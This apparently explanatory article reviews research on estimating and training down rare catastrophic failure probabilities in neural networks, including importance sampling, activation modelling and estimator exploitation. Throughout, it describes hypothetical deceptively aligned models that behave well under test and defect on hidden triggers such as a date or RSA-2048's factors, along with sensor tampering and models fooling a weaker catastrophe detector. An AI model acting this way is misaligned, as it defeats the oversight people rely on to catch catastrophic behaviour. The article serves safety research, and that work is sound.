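# Training neural networks to reduce estimated tail risk without exploiting estimator flaws

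## What is being proposed, and why train on an estimate instead of on failures already found?

Developers usually train neural networks to do well on average. That puts little pressure on events that almost never happen, and a few of those events could do enormous harm. A network's *tail risk* is the probability of such a very rare and very harmful output. The standard way to reduce it is to hunt for inputs on which the network misbehaves and to train the network on whatever turns up. In September 2024 Mark Xu proposed a different method in the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*: work out from the network itself how likely the harmful output is, even when nobody can find an input that produces it, and then train the network to bring that probability down. (The Alignment Research Center, or ARC, is a nonprofit that does mostly theoretical work on AI safety.)

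### The engineering assistant

Xu's running example is an AI engineering assistant, M, which takes a user's project description x and suggests an action M(x). Its owners want help with many kinds of project, but they can't accept even one suggestion, such as a doomsday device, that leads to large-scale harm. Xu uses "catastrophic" only for behaviour that must never happen, such as destroying all life on Earth, which excludes serious accidents such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian.

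Turning this into a number takes two more pieces. A *catastrophe detector*, C, is a program or model that reads an output of M and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. An *input distribution*, D, is a formally specified source of inputs, here a rule that gives every possible project description some probability of turning up. The assistant's tail risk is then

P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D,

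or in words, the chance that a project description from D leads the assistant to a suggestion that C marks as catastrophic.

Jacob Hilton (2025), in the talk *Low probability estimation*, explained that if a laboratory can run its model a billion times, the interesting cases are failures with a probability below one in a billion, which random testing may well miss. Hilton argued that such rare failures matter because their probability depends on D as much as on M. When the inputs change, a failure that was close to impossible can become much more likely.

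### What a search for failures misses

The search-and-fix method is called *adversarial training*. A red team, meaning people or programs that try to break the system, looks for inputs on which M fails, and the developers train M on them until it stops failing. In 2022, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at the safety laboratory Redwood Research tried this on a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. A generator suggested continuations of a text, and a classifier had to filter out those in which somebody got injured. The team developed several ways of finding injuries that the classifier missed, including a tool to help human attackers.

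Xu sees three ways such a search could miss a catastrophe. Users may accidentally enter inputs that the red team never considered. Users may also deliberately look for failures with more resources than the red team had, and people often jailbreak AI systems (get around their safety training) soon after release. Finally, an intelligent system may behave well on purpose whenever it suspects that it is in training.

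Even if a model has no bad intent, a long run of clean tests is weaker evidence than it looks. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Evan Hubinger, 2019) works out a simple case in which a model fails with the same unknown probability at every step and has gone through n steps of training without failing. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, the chance of at least one failure in m steps of deployment is m/(m + n + 1). After a million clean tests, the chance of at least one failure in a billion uses is about 99.9%. The assumption that every failure rate is equally plausible is harsh, since most people would expect a low one. But m can be far larger than n, because people use a popular product far more often than its makers can test it.

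That calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. A *deceptively aligned* model would break this assumption, because it has harmful aims but behaves well while it believes that people are training or testing it. Hilton imagines a model that checks on every input whether it is 2032 yet, and behaves perfectly until then. The red team can change the dates on the newspaper articles it gives the model, but a capable model may notice that other details don't fit.

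Paul Christiano, whose proposal Hubinger was developing, gave a harder example of a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody knew how to factor. A red team could suspect this and still be unable to produce the input. The factoring record is still far short of that size. Scientific American reported that the engineer Eric Lu had factored RSA-260, which has 260 digits. Hubinger's own variant was a model that misbehaves only when it is given a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which no red team could have supplied in 2019. That case was harder still, because nobody knew in 2019 whether such a proof existed, whereas RSA-2048 certainly has factors. A red team therefore couldn't even have shown that some input would trigger the misbehavior.

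### Why a deceptive model should have a higher tail risk

Xu's case for estimation assumes that no deceiver is perfect. A deceptively aligned assistant that almost always recognises a test will still mistake a small fraction of test inputs for a real opportunity and suggest the doomsday device. That fraction may be far too small for a red team to find by sampling, but it adds to the tail risk. A benign assistant isn't planning a catastrophe, so it could only cause one by accident, which is very unlikely because catastrophic actions are complicated. The deceptive assistant should therefore have a much higher tail risk than the benign one, though both risks are tiny.

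If the gap is that wide, a rough estimate is enough. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), a paper on testing trained agents that treats finding failures and estimating their rate as separate problems, defines an estimate as a ρ-approximation of the true probability p if it lies between p/ρ and pρ. Two such estimates will rank the assistants correctly whenever the deceptive one's true risk is more than ρ² times the benign one's. In an invented example where the true risks are 10⁻¹² and 10⁻³⁰, the ranking would still be correct if the higher risk were underestimated and the lower one overestimated, each by a factor of a hundred million. Xu argues informally that we don't need to know the exact chance that a benign model causes a catastrophe by mistake, because it's enough to notice that there are conditions under which a model would cause one deliberately.

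Xu concedes that this works only if the deceptive model's mistakes show up under D, the red team's distribution. If the model misbehaves only on one particular input, and D can't produce that input, then its tail risk on D may be no higher than a benign model's. Xu hopes the estimate could eventually incorporate whatever information the model itself has about the inputs it will meet, which would require much more than calculating a probability for a fixed D.

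### What the catastrophe detector has to do

All of this assumes a suitable detector C. Xu asks that C have a reasonable chance of catching any output from M that people would consider a catastrophe, and that it be possible to find a useful M that almost never triggers C. The second condition is needed because a detector that flagged everything would meet the first but rule out every useful assistant.

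Xu says that ARC doesn't know how to build a detector with both properties. The default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI system examine M's suggestions, and to give it advantages that make up for its weakness. The trusted system could take more time than M had, question M about each part of the suggestion, run its own experiments, and flag anything it doesn't understand.

"A reasonable chance" is a fairly lenient standard. If the weaker system recognises only one doomsday device in a thousand, the deceptive assistant's measured risk falls a thousandfold, but it may still be far above the benign assistant's. The plan fails if C can never recognise some catastrophes and M can tell which ones. False alarms can also ruin the plan. If C flags harmless outputs as catastrophic more often than a deceptive model slips up, the two kinds of model will look alike.

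The plan is to use the detector, C, to produce a model that doesn't need filtering, rather than to run C on everything the assistant suggests and block the bad suggestions. Xu assumes that such filtering would take too much computation, because a detector that deliberates at length is practical in training but not on every request for the life of the product. Blocking can also be catastrophic in a high-stakes situation where there is no safe action to fall back on.

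### The training loop

Eric Neyman stated the scheme most plainly in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025): build a detector, then optimise D and M against each other.

1. The developers build C, for instance from several GPT-5 models that investigate each output together.
2. An attacker, human or automated, proposes a distribution D on which a catastrophe seems possible.
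3. An estimator computes an approximate value of P(C(M(x)) = 1) for the current M and D. It doesn't need an example of a failure to do this.
4. The attacker adjusts D to raise the estimate.
5. The developers adjust M's parameters to lower the estimate on the new D.
6. Attacker and developers repeat steps 3 to 5 until no D that the attacker can find gives a worrying number.

The developers would also have to keep training M on its ordinary job, because an assistant that always returned a blank page would have no tail risk.

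The attacker's task is easier than a red team's because a distribution can leave details undecided. In the 2032 example, Hilton suggests, the attacker can't forge a convincing newspaper because it doesn't know who will be president. But it can randomise the name and any other doubtful details until some combination in D would convince the model. Almost every sample from that D will be unconvincing, so sampling returns a long string of zeros and gives the attacker no information about how to improve D. If an estimate rises from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻¹² when the attacker changes a detail, it shows that the change helped.

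Xu's 2024 version is specific to one method of computing the estimate. In it, D is a multivariate Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀. The attacker picks μ₀ and Σ₀ to maximise the estimated probability of catastrophe, and the developers then train M to minimise it. If Σ₀ is zero, D is a single input and the procedure is ordinary adversarial training.

Xu also applies the idea to SmartVault, a thought experiment from ARC's earlier work. An AI guards a diamond, and its trainers can judge the result only through sensors. Someone, possibly the AI itself, could tamper with the sensors so that the diamond appears safe when it is gone. The trainers have no examples of skilled tampering to train against. But even a skilled tamperer might get caught one time in a trillion, so the trainers could estimate the probability of *detectable* tampering and minimise it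 without having seen a case.

Neyman calls the two-step scheme a fine starting point but names two large obstacles: a model smarter than C could learn to fool it, and nobody knows how to compute the expected catastrophe rate efficiently when catastrophes are rare. By 2026 the loop had become the last stage of a longer plan, which Mike Winer describes from a personal point of view in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. The plan is to monitor training to detect structure as the model acquires it, turn that structure into advice for an estimator, use the estimator to get a probability of catastrophe, and "then optimize the model against that estimate." Winer lists five ingredients, one of them optional, and ARC has some of them only in outline. He also says the estimator must be "adversarially robust", a requirement Xu's post hadn't spelled out.

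### Relaxed adversarial training

Before ARC developed its version of the idea, Christiano proposed letting an attacker describe a situation instead of producing a concrete input. Hubinger calls such a description a *pseudo-input*. For example, "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" is a valid pseudo-input even if nobody can write the input down. Christiano wanted it to be feasible for the model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and easy for the attacker to find a pseudo-input on which it doesn't, if one exists. This approach is called *relaxed adversarial training* because it relaxes the attacker's task.

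Hubinger put probabilities into it. Treat a pseudo-input as a condition α that an input x may or may not meet. The chance of unacceptable behaviour in deployment is then roughly the largest value, over all the conditions α the attacker might name, of

P(α(x)) · P(C(M, x) = 1 | α(x)), with x drawn from deployment.

This is the chance that the situation comes up, times the chance that M misbehaves if it does. Hubinger proposed penalising M in training by this product, with a strengthened copy of M as the overseer estimating both probabilities, so this was already a proposal to train on an estimate. Hubinger also considered letting α be "M misbehaves on x", which reduces the product to the probability of misbehaviour in deployment. This is Xu's tail risk with deployment as D. Xu expects ARC's methods to be instances of the relaxation that this older proposal needs. The main change is that ARC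 wants to calculate the estimate from the network's structure, whereas Hubinger relied on an AI overseer's judgement.

### A number to read and a number to push down

A laboratory could use an estimate of tail risk only as a measurement. It would train M without using the estimator, then estimate the trained model's tail risk to help decide whether to release it. The estimate might be too high or too low, but training would not have favoured either error.

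The estimate equals the true risk plus an error. Each training update changes M's parameters in whatever direction lowers that sum, whether by reducing the true risk or by making the error more negative. Hilton describes using the estimate to choose among finished models, which carries a little of the same pressure, since the model with the lowest estimate may be the one whose risk the estimator most understates. Picking the best of ten models applies that pressure only once, whereas gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters that trains a network, applies it at every update.

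Hubinger had stated the matching requirement in 2019, that if the overseer puts the probability of unacceptable behaviour below some ε, the true probability must also be below ε. Hubinger also pointed out that the scheme doesn't have to work for every conceivable model, only for those that training could pass through. But when the estimate is the training target, it affects which models those are. An estimator that researchers have found accurate on ordinary networks may be inaccurate on a network trained to lower that estimator's output.

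## How can a probability too small to sample be estimated and turned into a loss?

Plain sampling draws n inputs from D and estimates the tail risk as the share on which C flags M's output. For a very rare failure, that share is almost always zero. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that it will be zero whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

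An estimate of zero can't guide the training of M, just as it can't guide the attacker. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how the estimate changes with that weight. Here every term in the average is zero and stays zero after a small change in the weights, so the gradient is zero and the weights don't change. If one of the n samples does happen to be a failure, which is unlikely, the estimate jumps to 1/n, far above the true risk. A usable loss must be above zero before any failure has been observed, and must fall smoothly as failure becomes less likely.

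Eric Neyman's example, in the 2025 post for the Alignment Research Center, gives such a number. Suppose C flags an output only when three conditions all hold, and someone who has studied C, M and D knows that the three are independent. If each holds on one input in a million, the probability of catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Measuring the three conditions separately takes about 3 million samples, compared with about 10¹⁸ to observe all three at once. Three million is a bare minimum, since a one-in-a-million condition has a 37% chance of not appearing in a million samples. But even a hundred million samples would be ten billion times fewer than 10¹⁸.

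Training can also change the product. If a change to M halves the frequency of one condition, the estimate halves, even though nobody has ever seen all three together. This works only if the conditions are independent. Neyman doesn't expect people to spot such structure by eye in a real network. ARC wants an algorithm that takes a formal description of the structure as input. That description could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a human.

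### Importance sampling

A more established method is to make the failure common and then correct for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of input x under D, and let q be another distribution that favours inputs on which M fails. Then

P(C(M(x)) = 1) = E[ (p(x)/q(x)) · C(M(x)) ], with x drawn from q on the right-hand side.

Suppose the failing inputs have a total probability of 10⁻⁹ under p, and q makes each of them 10⁸ times more likely. About one in ten samples from q then fails, and each failure is weighted by 10⁻⁸, so the estimate averages 10⁻⁹. The estimate is correct on average for any q that gives some probability to every failing input, but a good q is hard to find.

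Wu and Hilton built two versions for language models, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and give every possible next token a score, called a logit. In their tests, the model always outputs the token with the highest logit, and the rare event is that it outputs a particular target token t.

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) goes through the input position by position and makes a token likelier if the gradient suggests that it raises the target's logit.
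- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so that q(x) is proportional to p(x) · exp(M_t(x)/T). Here M_t(x) is the target's logit, and a lower temperature T makes the walk favour high logits more strongly. Unlike ITGIS, it can pick up combinations of tokens that matter only together.

Wu and Hilton adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for writing jailbreaks, to choose the changes in MHIS. Most red-teaming methods could work the same way if we can compute the ratio p(x)/q(x).

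This close relation to red-teaming limits what importance sampling can add to training. Only failing inputs contribute to the average, so gradient descent has to lower it by changing M's behaviour on the failures sampled from q. Wu and Hilton conclude that this is essentially adversarial training. The weights p(x)/q(x) do measure how much each failure matters under D. But if no failures are found, the estimate is zero and there is again nothing to train on.

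### Modelling the activations

Activation modelling avoids the search. In the 2024 post for the Alignment Research Center, Mark Xu treats C as a neural network too, so that M and C form one long network that takes in a project description and puts out a 0 or a 1. The simplest of Xu's methods carries a Gaussian through it:

1. Start with a Gaussian input distribution D, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀.
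2. Work out the mean and covariance of the activations (the network's internal values) after the next layer.
3. Pretend that those activations are Gaussian too, with that mean and covariance.
4. Repeat to the end of the network and read off the probability of a 1.

A layer that only multiplies by a weight matrix W changes the mean to exactly Wμ and the covariance to exactly WΣWᵀ. Nonlinear functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, need an approximation because their output is no longer Gaussian (a bell curve), though its mean still has a formula. If a value has mean μ and standard deviation σ before the ReLU, its mean afterwards is μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ), where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. Xu matches the mean and covariance because the Gaussian that shares them is the closest one to the true distribution by a standard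 measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Suppose C finally flags an output when a single number z exceeds a threshold τ. With mean μ and standard deviation σ for z, the estimated risk is

1 − Φ((τ − μ)/σ).

A threshold τ six standard deviations above the mean of z gives a probability of about 10⁻⁹, and seven standard deviations gives about 10⁻¹². These estimates don't require any samples of z near τ.

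The final μ and σ depend on the weights through differentiable operations, so backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients in a network, can compute how each weight affects the estimate. It would make sense to minimise the logarithm of the estimate, because when the estimate is near 10⁻⁹, its gradient is also tiny. If the mean is six standard deviations from the threshold, an update that moves it another tenth of a standard deviation away cuts the estimate almost in half.

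Xu's second sketch replaces the Gaussian with a sum of features, which are directions in activation space that switch on independently. Features are usually found with a sparse autoencoder, which learns from samples that are unlikely to include a catastrophe. Xu proposed computing a bound on the autoencoder's loss by formula, so that it would account for very rare inputs. But that loss is still an average, so the autoencoder might not learn a feature for "lethality", which could matter enormously for the risk of catastrophe but hardly at all for describing ordinary behaviour. Xu left open what loss would do better.

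Wu and Hilton's main method of this type, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), models only the last layer. They do n ordinary runs of the model and record the activation vector from each, just before the model turns it into logits. They rescale these vectors so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. They then find the shortest rescaled vector for which the model would output the target token, and split the rescaled vector from each run i into a part aᵢ along the direction of this shortest vector and a remainder bᵢ.

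If the two parts are independent, any a could have occurred with any b. Pairing each aᵢ with each bⱼ therefore turns n real activations into n² synthetic ones, or about 4.3 billion when n = 65,536. The estimate is the fraction of these for which the model would output the target. It can be computed without checking every pair, because for each b the values of a that produce the target form a single interval, and sorting the aᵢ makes it easy to count how many fall inside it.

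How much this helps depends on how evenly the two parts contribute to the rare output. Wu and Hilton analyse an idealised case in which both parts are Gaussian. If they contribute equally, QLD needs about p^(−1/2) samples for an event of probability p, or some 32,000 for a one-in-a-billion event. If only the a part matters, QLD needs a billion, like plain sampling. QLD as published isn't ready to serve as a loss, because its estimate is based on a fraction of synthetic samples, which changes in jumps as the weights change. Gradient descent would need a smoothed version.

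*Latent adversarial training* is another method that works on activations and doesn't need a failing input. It searches for a change to the network's activations that causes misbehavior, then trains the network to behave well despite that change. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* loosely compares this to sampling from an activation model made up of real-data activations plus Gaussian noise. If the search picks the worst change within a fixed size limit, it doesn't produce a probability. An estimate from an activation model weights each activation by its probability, so developers can distinguish a risk of 10⁻⁶ from one of 10⁻¹². Both methods may train the network partly on activations that no real input produces.

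### Wu and Hilton's comparison

Wu and Hilton (ICLR 2025) tested the methods on language models with one, two and four layers, small enough to find the true probabilities by brute force. They used eight input distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters, Python code ending in a colon, Spanish text, and capital letters after "He screamed:". In all eight, each token is independent of the others. They developed the methods on four of the distributions and held back the other four until the methods were final. Results were similar on both sets.

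For each model and distribution, they ran 2³² random inputs (about 4.3 billion) to estimate the true probabilities. They then picked 256 target tokens at random from those with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The hexadecimal strings had only 159 such tokens on the two-layer model and 135 on the four-layer one, so they used them all. The estimates are rough at the bottom of the range, since an event of probability 10⁻⁹ turns up only about four times in 2³² samples.

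Each method had a budget of about 2¹⁶ model calls, or 65,536, too few for plain sampling to see most of the targets even once. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7 and one ten times too high costs 1.4. Because an estimate of zero would cost infinitely much, they first adjusted each method's outputs with a fitted curve. Plain sampling then amounts to guessing the best constant. The average losses were as follows (lower is better):

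| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant (plain sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Gaussian Logit Difference is a simple baseline that fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. On average, both importance sampling methods beat both activation methods at every model size. Of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, QLD was best only for Spanish text on the one-layer model. Its relative performance also fell as the models grew, whereas MHIS did best on the largest. QLD improved with more samples but stopped improving before it matched importance sampling, which Wu and Hilton attribute to a poor independence assumption.

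The comparison did favour importance sampling in one respect. Importance sampling needed a new set of samples for each of the 256 target tokens, while QLD reused one set for all of them.

Wu and Hilton still prefer the activation approach for the long run because it would beat importance sampling when the inputs that produce an output are infeasible to find. For example, if a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit string, finding an input that gives one particular hash is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would return zero. Treating the output as random gives an estimate of about 2⁻²⁵⁶ without finding such an input. The model that misbehaves on the factors of RSA-2048 poses the same difficulty for a search. The 256-token tests included no such case, because a plain search could find inputs for many of the targets.

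Wu and Hilton kept all of these models fixed and measured how close the estimates came to the true values. They suggested using gradient descent to lower an estimate, but they didn't train any model that way.

Working in the same setting, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, objected that the fitted curve requires knowing the true probabilities, which a developer lacks. They proposed a scoring rule that stays finite at zero. Their own estimator also works on activations but replaces QLD's independence assumption with a series of increasing thresholds. It estimates how often the target's score clears a low threshold, then how often the activations that cleared it also clear a higher one, and so on. Nine steps with a one-in-ten chance each give a probability of 10⁻⁹. Between steps, the method randomly perturbs the surviving activations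 while keeping them plausible under a distribution fitted to real ones.

When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method beat the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, QLD could do better because it tends to overestimate.

### From single tokens to whole answers

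A single token is a poor proxy for a dangerous plan, and work in 2026 moved on to complete answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed question when it picks its words partly at random. Llama-3.1-8B seemed safe when judged by its single most likely response, which was harmful for only 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. But when sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

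For importance sampling, they needed a version of the model that misbehaves often but otherwise resembles the original. They made one by *activation steering*, which pushes the model towards unsafe answers by adding a vector to its activations. They then sampled answers from the steered model and weighted each by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. This matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. Those probabilities are much higher than the ones Wu and Hilton targeted, and the comparison can't test much lower ones because each brute-force estimate used 10,000 samples.

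A developer could in principle differentiate this estimate and train the original model to lower it. That would lower the probability of the particular harmful answers the steered model produced, so it would again be training on failures already found.

Pernice and Aranguri later had more success with a similar pair of models, Qwen 3 4B and a copy with its tendency to refuse removed. They blended the two models' logits in varying proportions and measured how often each blend complied with a harmful request. The logarithm of that rate fell roughly in a straight line as the blend approached the original, so they extended the line to estimate the original's own rate. They tested whether the method could identify which requests the original would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries, among those it had refused 100 times in a row. The method did this as well as plain sampling while using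 up to 30 times fewer tries, and it beat importance sampling. But the straight line is only an observed pattern, and the method needs a second model in which the behaviour is common, which may not exist for a catastrophe that nobody has yet seen.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used techniques from statistical physics to estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. Their sampler repeatedly cuts a story off, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the result in a way that favours unusual text. They then combined samples from several strengths of this bias to recover the original probabilities.

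### Random networks and a training run

ARC meanwhile went back to the layer-by-layer approach and tried to make it provably good in a simpler case. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks that alternate weight matrices with a function such as ReLU. The weights were random and the inputs Gaussian. (This Wu is Wilson Wu; Hilton's co-author on the language model paper was Gabriel Wu.)

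Their method, *cumulant propagation*, extends Xu's. Cumulants are statistics that describe a distribution in increasing detail. First-order cumulants are the means, second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, and third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness. All cumulants beyond the second order are zero for a Gaussian, so including them corrects for treating every layer as Gaussian. For a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, the team proved that the method can reach a given small error n times faster than sampling, where n is the network's width. In tests on ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

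The rare-event test used networks whose last ReLU was replaced with a threshold, so that the output was 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. It covered 205 random seeds at width 256, with cumulants up to the third order. With the same amount of computation, sampling could process only 5,695 inputs, so it was useless for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller than that, around 2 in a million. It outperformed every alternative until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller, and beyond that no method did much better than guessing zero.

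One alternative estimated the mean and variance of the final value by sampling and fitted a Gaussian, and it did clearly worse. The team got similar results when they computed the mean and variance by propagation, so most of the error came from ignoring the higher cumulants. This is evidence against using Xu's Gaussian method to estimate tail probabilities, even on random networks.

Wu and colleagues also trained a network on one of their estimates, though not on the probability of a rare event. They took a random "teacher" network of width 16 and trained a "student" of width 8 to imitate it, both with four hidden layers. The loss was the average squared difference between their outputs A and B, which depends only on means, variances and covariances:

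E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

The team fed both networks the same Gaussian input, propagated the means and covariances through them, and ran 256 steps of gradient descent on the result without drawing any samples. For comparison, they trained another student in the ordinary way, with 36 random inputs per step, which takes about as much computation.

So gradients from such an estimate can train a network, at least a tiny one. Wu and colleagues note that Fischer and colleagues had already trained small networks on propagated statistics in 2022, for tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. That training also used ordinary average losses. None of the work described above includes an experiment that trains a network to lower the estimated probability of a rare event.

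The student trained on the estimate learned well, but slightly less efficiently than the one trained on samples. Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, their accuracy guarantees hold for random networks, and a network stops being random as it trains. Second, sampling errors are random and tend to cancel over many steps, while the propagated estimate has no random noise but has a bias that may not cancel.

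## How can training lower the estimate without lowering the risk?

Write Q for the estimated tail risk of M on a fixed D, P for the true risk, and e for the error, so that Q = P + e. All three depend on M's weights, and their gradients add up in the same way:

∇Q = ∇P + ∇e.

Gradient descent moves the weights a small step, of size η, against ∇Q. To a first approximation the estimate falls by η|∇Q|², whatever the two parts are. The true risk changes by

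−η(|∇P|² + ∇P·∇e).

If ∇P and ∇e are at right angles, the true risk P falls as fast as it would with a perfect estimator, but the error e also falls, so the estimate falls faster than the true risk. If ∇e points against ∇P strongly enough, the true risk rises while the estimate falls. *Estimator exploitation* means lowering the estimate by pushing e further below zero, with no matching fall in P. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

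Training can lower an estimate based on the network's internals without changing any of the network's outputs, which it can't do to an estimate from plain sampling. Two networks can give the same output on every input but compute it differently. Their true risks are equal, and so are their failure counts on any given sample of inputs, but a method that reads the weights may give them different estimates. If training moves the network M through a series of such equivalent networks, the true risk P stays constant, so any change in the estimate is a change in its error. M's performance on its ordinary task also stays constant, so the rest of the training loss doesn't penalize the change.

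### Picking the lowest estimate

Selection can produce the same illusion without any gradient. Suppose a laboratory has k models with true risks P₁, …, Pₖ, and an estimator that is right on average for each of them. It releases the model with the lowest estimate. Then

E[min Qᵢ] ≤ min E[Qᵢ] = min Pᵢ,

because the lowest estimate can never exceed the estimate for the truly safest model. The released model's true risk is at least min Pᵢ, so on average the winner looks safer than it is. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse.

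If ten equally risky models have risk estimates that are typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction (normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one in the base-10 logarithm), the lowest estimate will typically be about 35 times too low. With a million such models, it would be about 70,000 times too low. The networks that a training run passes through aren't independent like these, since each is a small change from the last. But gradient descent doesn't rely on chance to find an underestimate, because the gradient reflects how the error changes with the network's weights.

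### One trigger counted three times

Here is an invented example of an error that training could exploit. M behaves catastrophically when three internal signals are all on. A certain trigger, present in one input in a thousand, always switches on all three. The true risk is 10⁻³. An estimator that measures each signal separately, finds that each is on in one input in a thousand, and treats them as independent will report

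10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹.

This is the arithmetic of Neyman's three-condition example, applied where the conditions aren't independent.

Gradient descent could get there smoothly. Suppose that at the start the first signal detects the trigger and the other two are on for every input, so they make no difference. The estimate is then 10⁻³ × b², where b is how often each of the other two is on and starts at 1. Training could make those two signals more selective while keeping them on whenever the trigger is present. As b falls from 1 to 10⁻³, the estimate falls by a factor of a million, but the true risk stays the same because M's outputs never change. This is therefore one of the paths along which the whole gradient is error.

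A few thousand test runs would expose the error in this case, because an event with probability one in a thousand is easy to sample. If the trigger had a probability of 10⁻¹², the same three signals would lower the estimate to 10⁻³⁶, and no feasible number of test runs would reveal the error.

A commenter on Xu's post described a model that plans to defect when somebody factors RSA-2048, and that first runs N consistency checks to make sure it isn't being fooled. If somebody really has factored the number, all N checks pass for that one reason. An estimator that misses this common cause understates the risk by a factor exponential in N. The commenter expected the pattern to be fairly common even without such exotic triggers, because networks often combine many pieces of evidence to infer one underlying fact. The error may therefore exist before anyone trains on the estimate, and training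 would then reward adding more checks.

Some shared causes are easy to account for. The Alignment Research Center's 2025 post gives the circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), where each x is a fair coin flip. Its true average is 1/8, the chance that all three are on. A method that tracks only averages gives 1/16, because it treats the two halves as independent even though both use x₂. Adding the covariance between the halves, also 1/16, gives the exact answer.

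The Alignment Research Center's 2024 post gives a harder example, which Xu credits to Thomas Read, where covariances don't help. The example uses a pseudorandom function h, whose outputs are fixed but look like coin flips. A network's first layer computes h(x) and passes on both h(x) and x. The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two values agree. They always agree, so the true probability of a 1 is 1. But an estimator that models one layer at a time can't capture how h(x) relates to x, so it treats the two values as independent coin flips and estimates 0.5.

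A network can compound this factor-of-two error by repeating the comparison. Suppose M misbehaved only when thirty such comparisons, each with its own pseudorandom function, all came out equal. Because they always come out equal, M would misbehave on every input, but the layer-by-layer estimate would be 2⁻³⁰, or less than one in a billion.

Xu describes a related weakness, credited to Neyman, involving checks that can never fail. Every set of activations in a real run comes from an actual input, so a network that checks its own activations for consistency will always find them consistent. An approximate model of the activations usually assigns some probability to impossible combinations, so it predicts that the checks sometimes fail. If catastrophe requires every check to pass, each added check lowers the estimate without changing the risk. Xu concludes that such estimates could be arbitrarily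 disconnected from what M does.

### Why training might find these errors

Nobody can track every correlation in a large network. In replies to commenters, Xu explained that ARC hopes to ignore the ones that are more or less accidental. An estimator should treat these as random and track the correlations that gradient descent selected because they helped M do its job. Training wasn't manipulating the accidental correlations, so M's behaviour hopefully doesn't depend much on their exact values.

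That reasoning is plausible for a network trained only on its ordinary task. It's much weaker once the estimate is part of the loss, because gradient descent can then lower the loss by changing exactly the correlations that the estimator treats as random.

In an example from Xu's post, M behaves catastrophically when its input satisfies every clause of a logical formula, and each clause holds if at least one of three conditions holds. With random true-or-false inputs, a single clause holds with probability 7/8. Treating 100 clauses as independent gives (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million, which is a sensible estimate for a randomly chosen formula. But if something selected the formula so that all 100 clauses contain the same condition, the whole formula holds whenever that condition does, so its true probability is at least 1/2, while the estimate is still about 1.6 in a million.

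The accuracy guarantees for cumulant propagation have the same limitation, because they average over random weights. A small average error still allows large errors on a few unusual networks, and minimising the estimate is a way of searching for those networks. Wu and colleagues list both trained and adversarially chosen networks as open problems. They also found that their method's squared error grows roughly as Lᴷ for L hidden layers when it tracks cumulants up to order K, whereas sampling error doesn't grow with depth. This matters because the network being estimated includes the catastrophe detector, C, which may deliberate at length and so be far deeper than M.

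Xu raised this problem early, when asked why ARC's estimates should do better than certified bounds, which are guaranteed but often very loose. Xu answered that a best guess doesn't have to cover every possibility, but that this brings the opposite problem of knowing whether the estimates are reasonable at all, "especially when you train against them."

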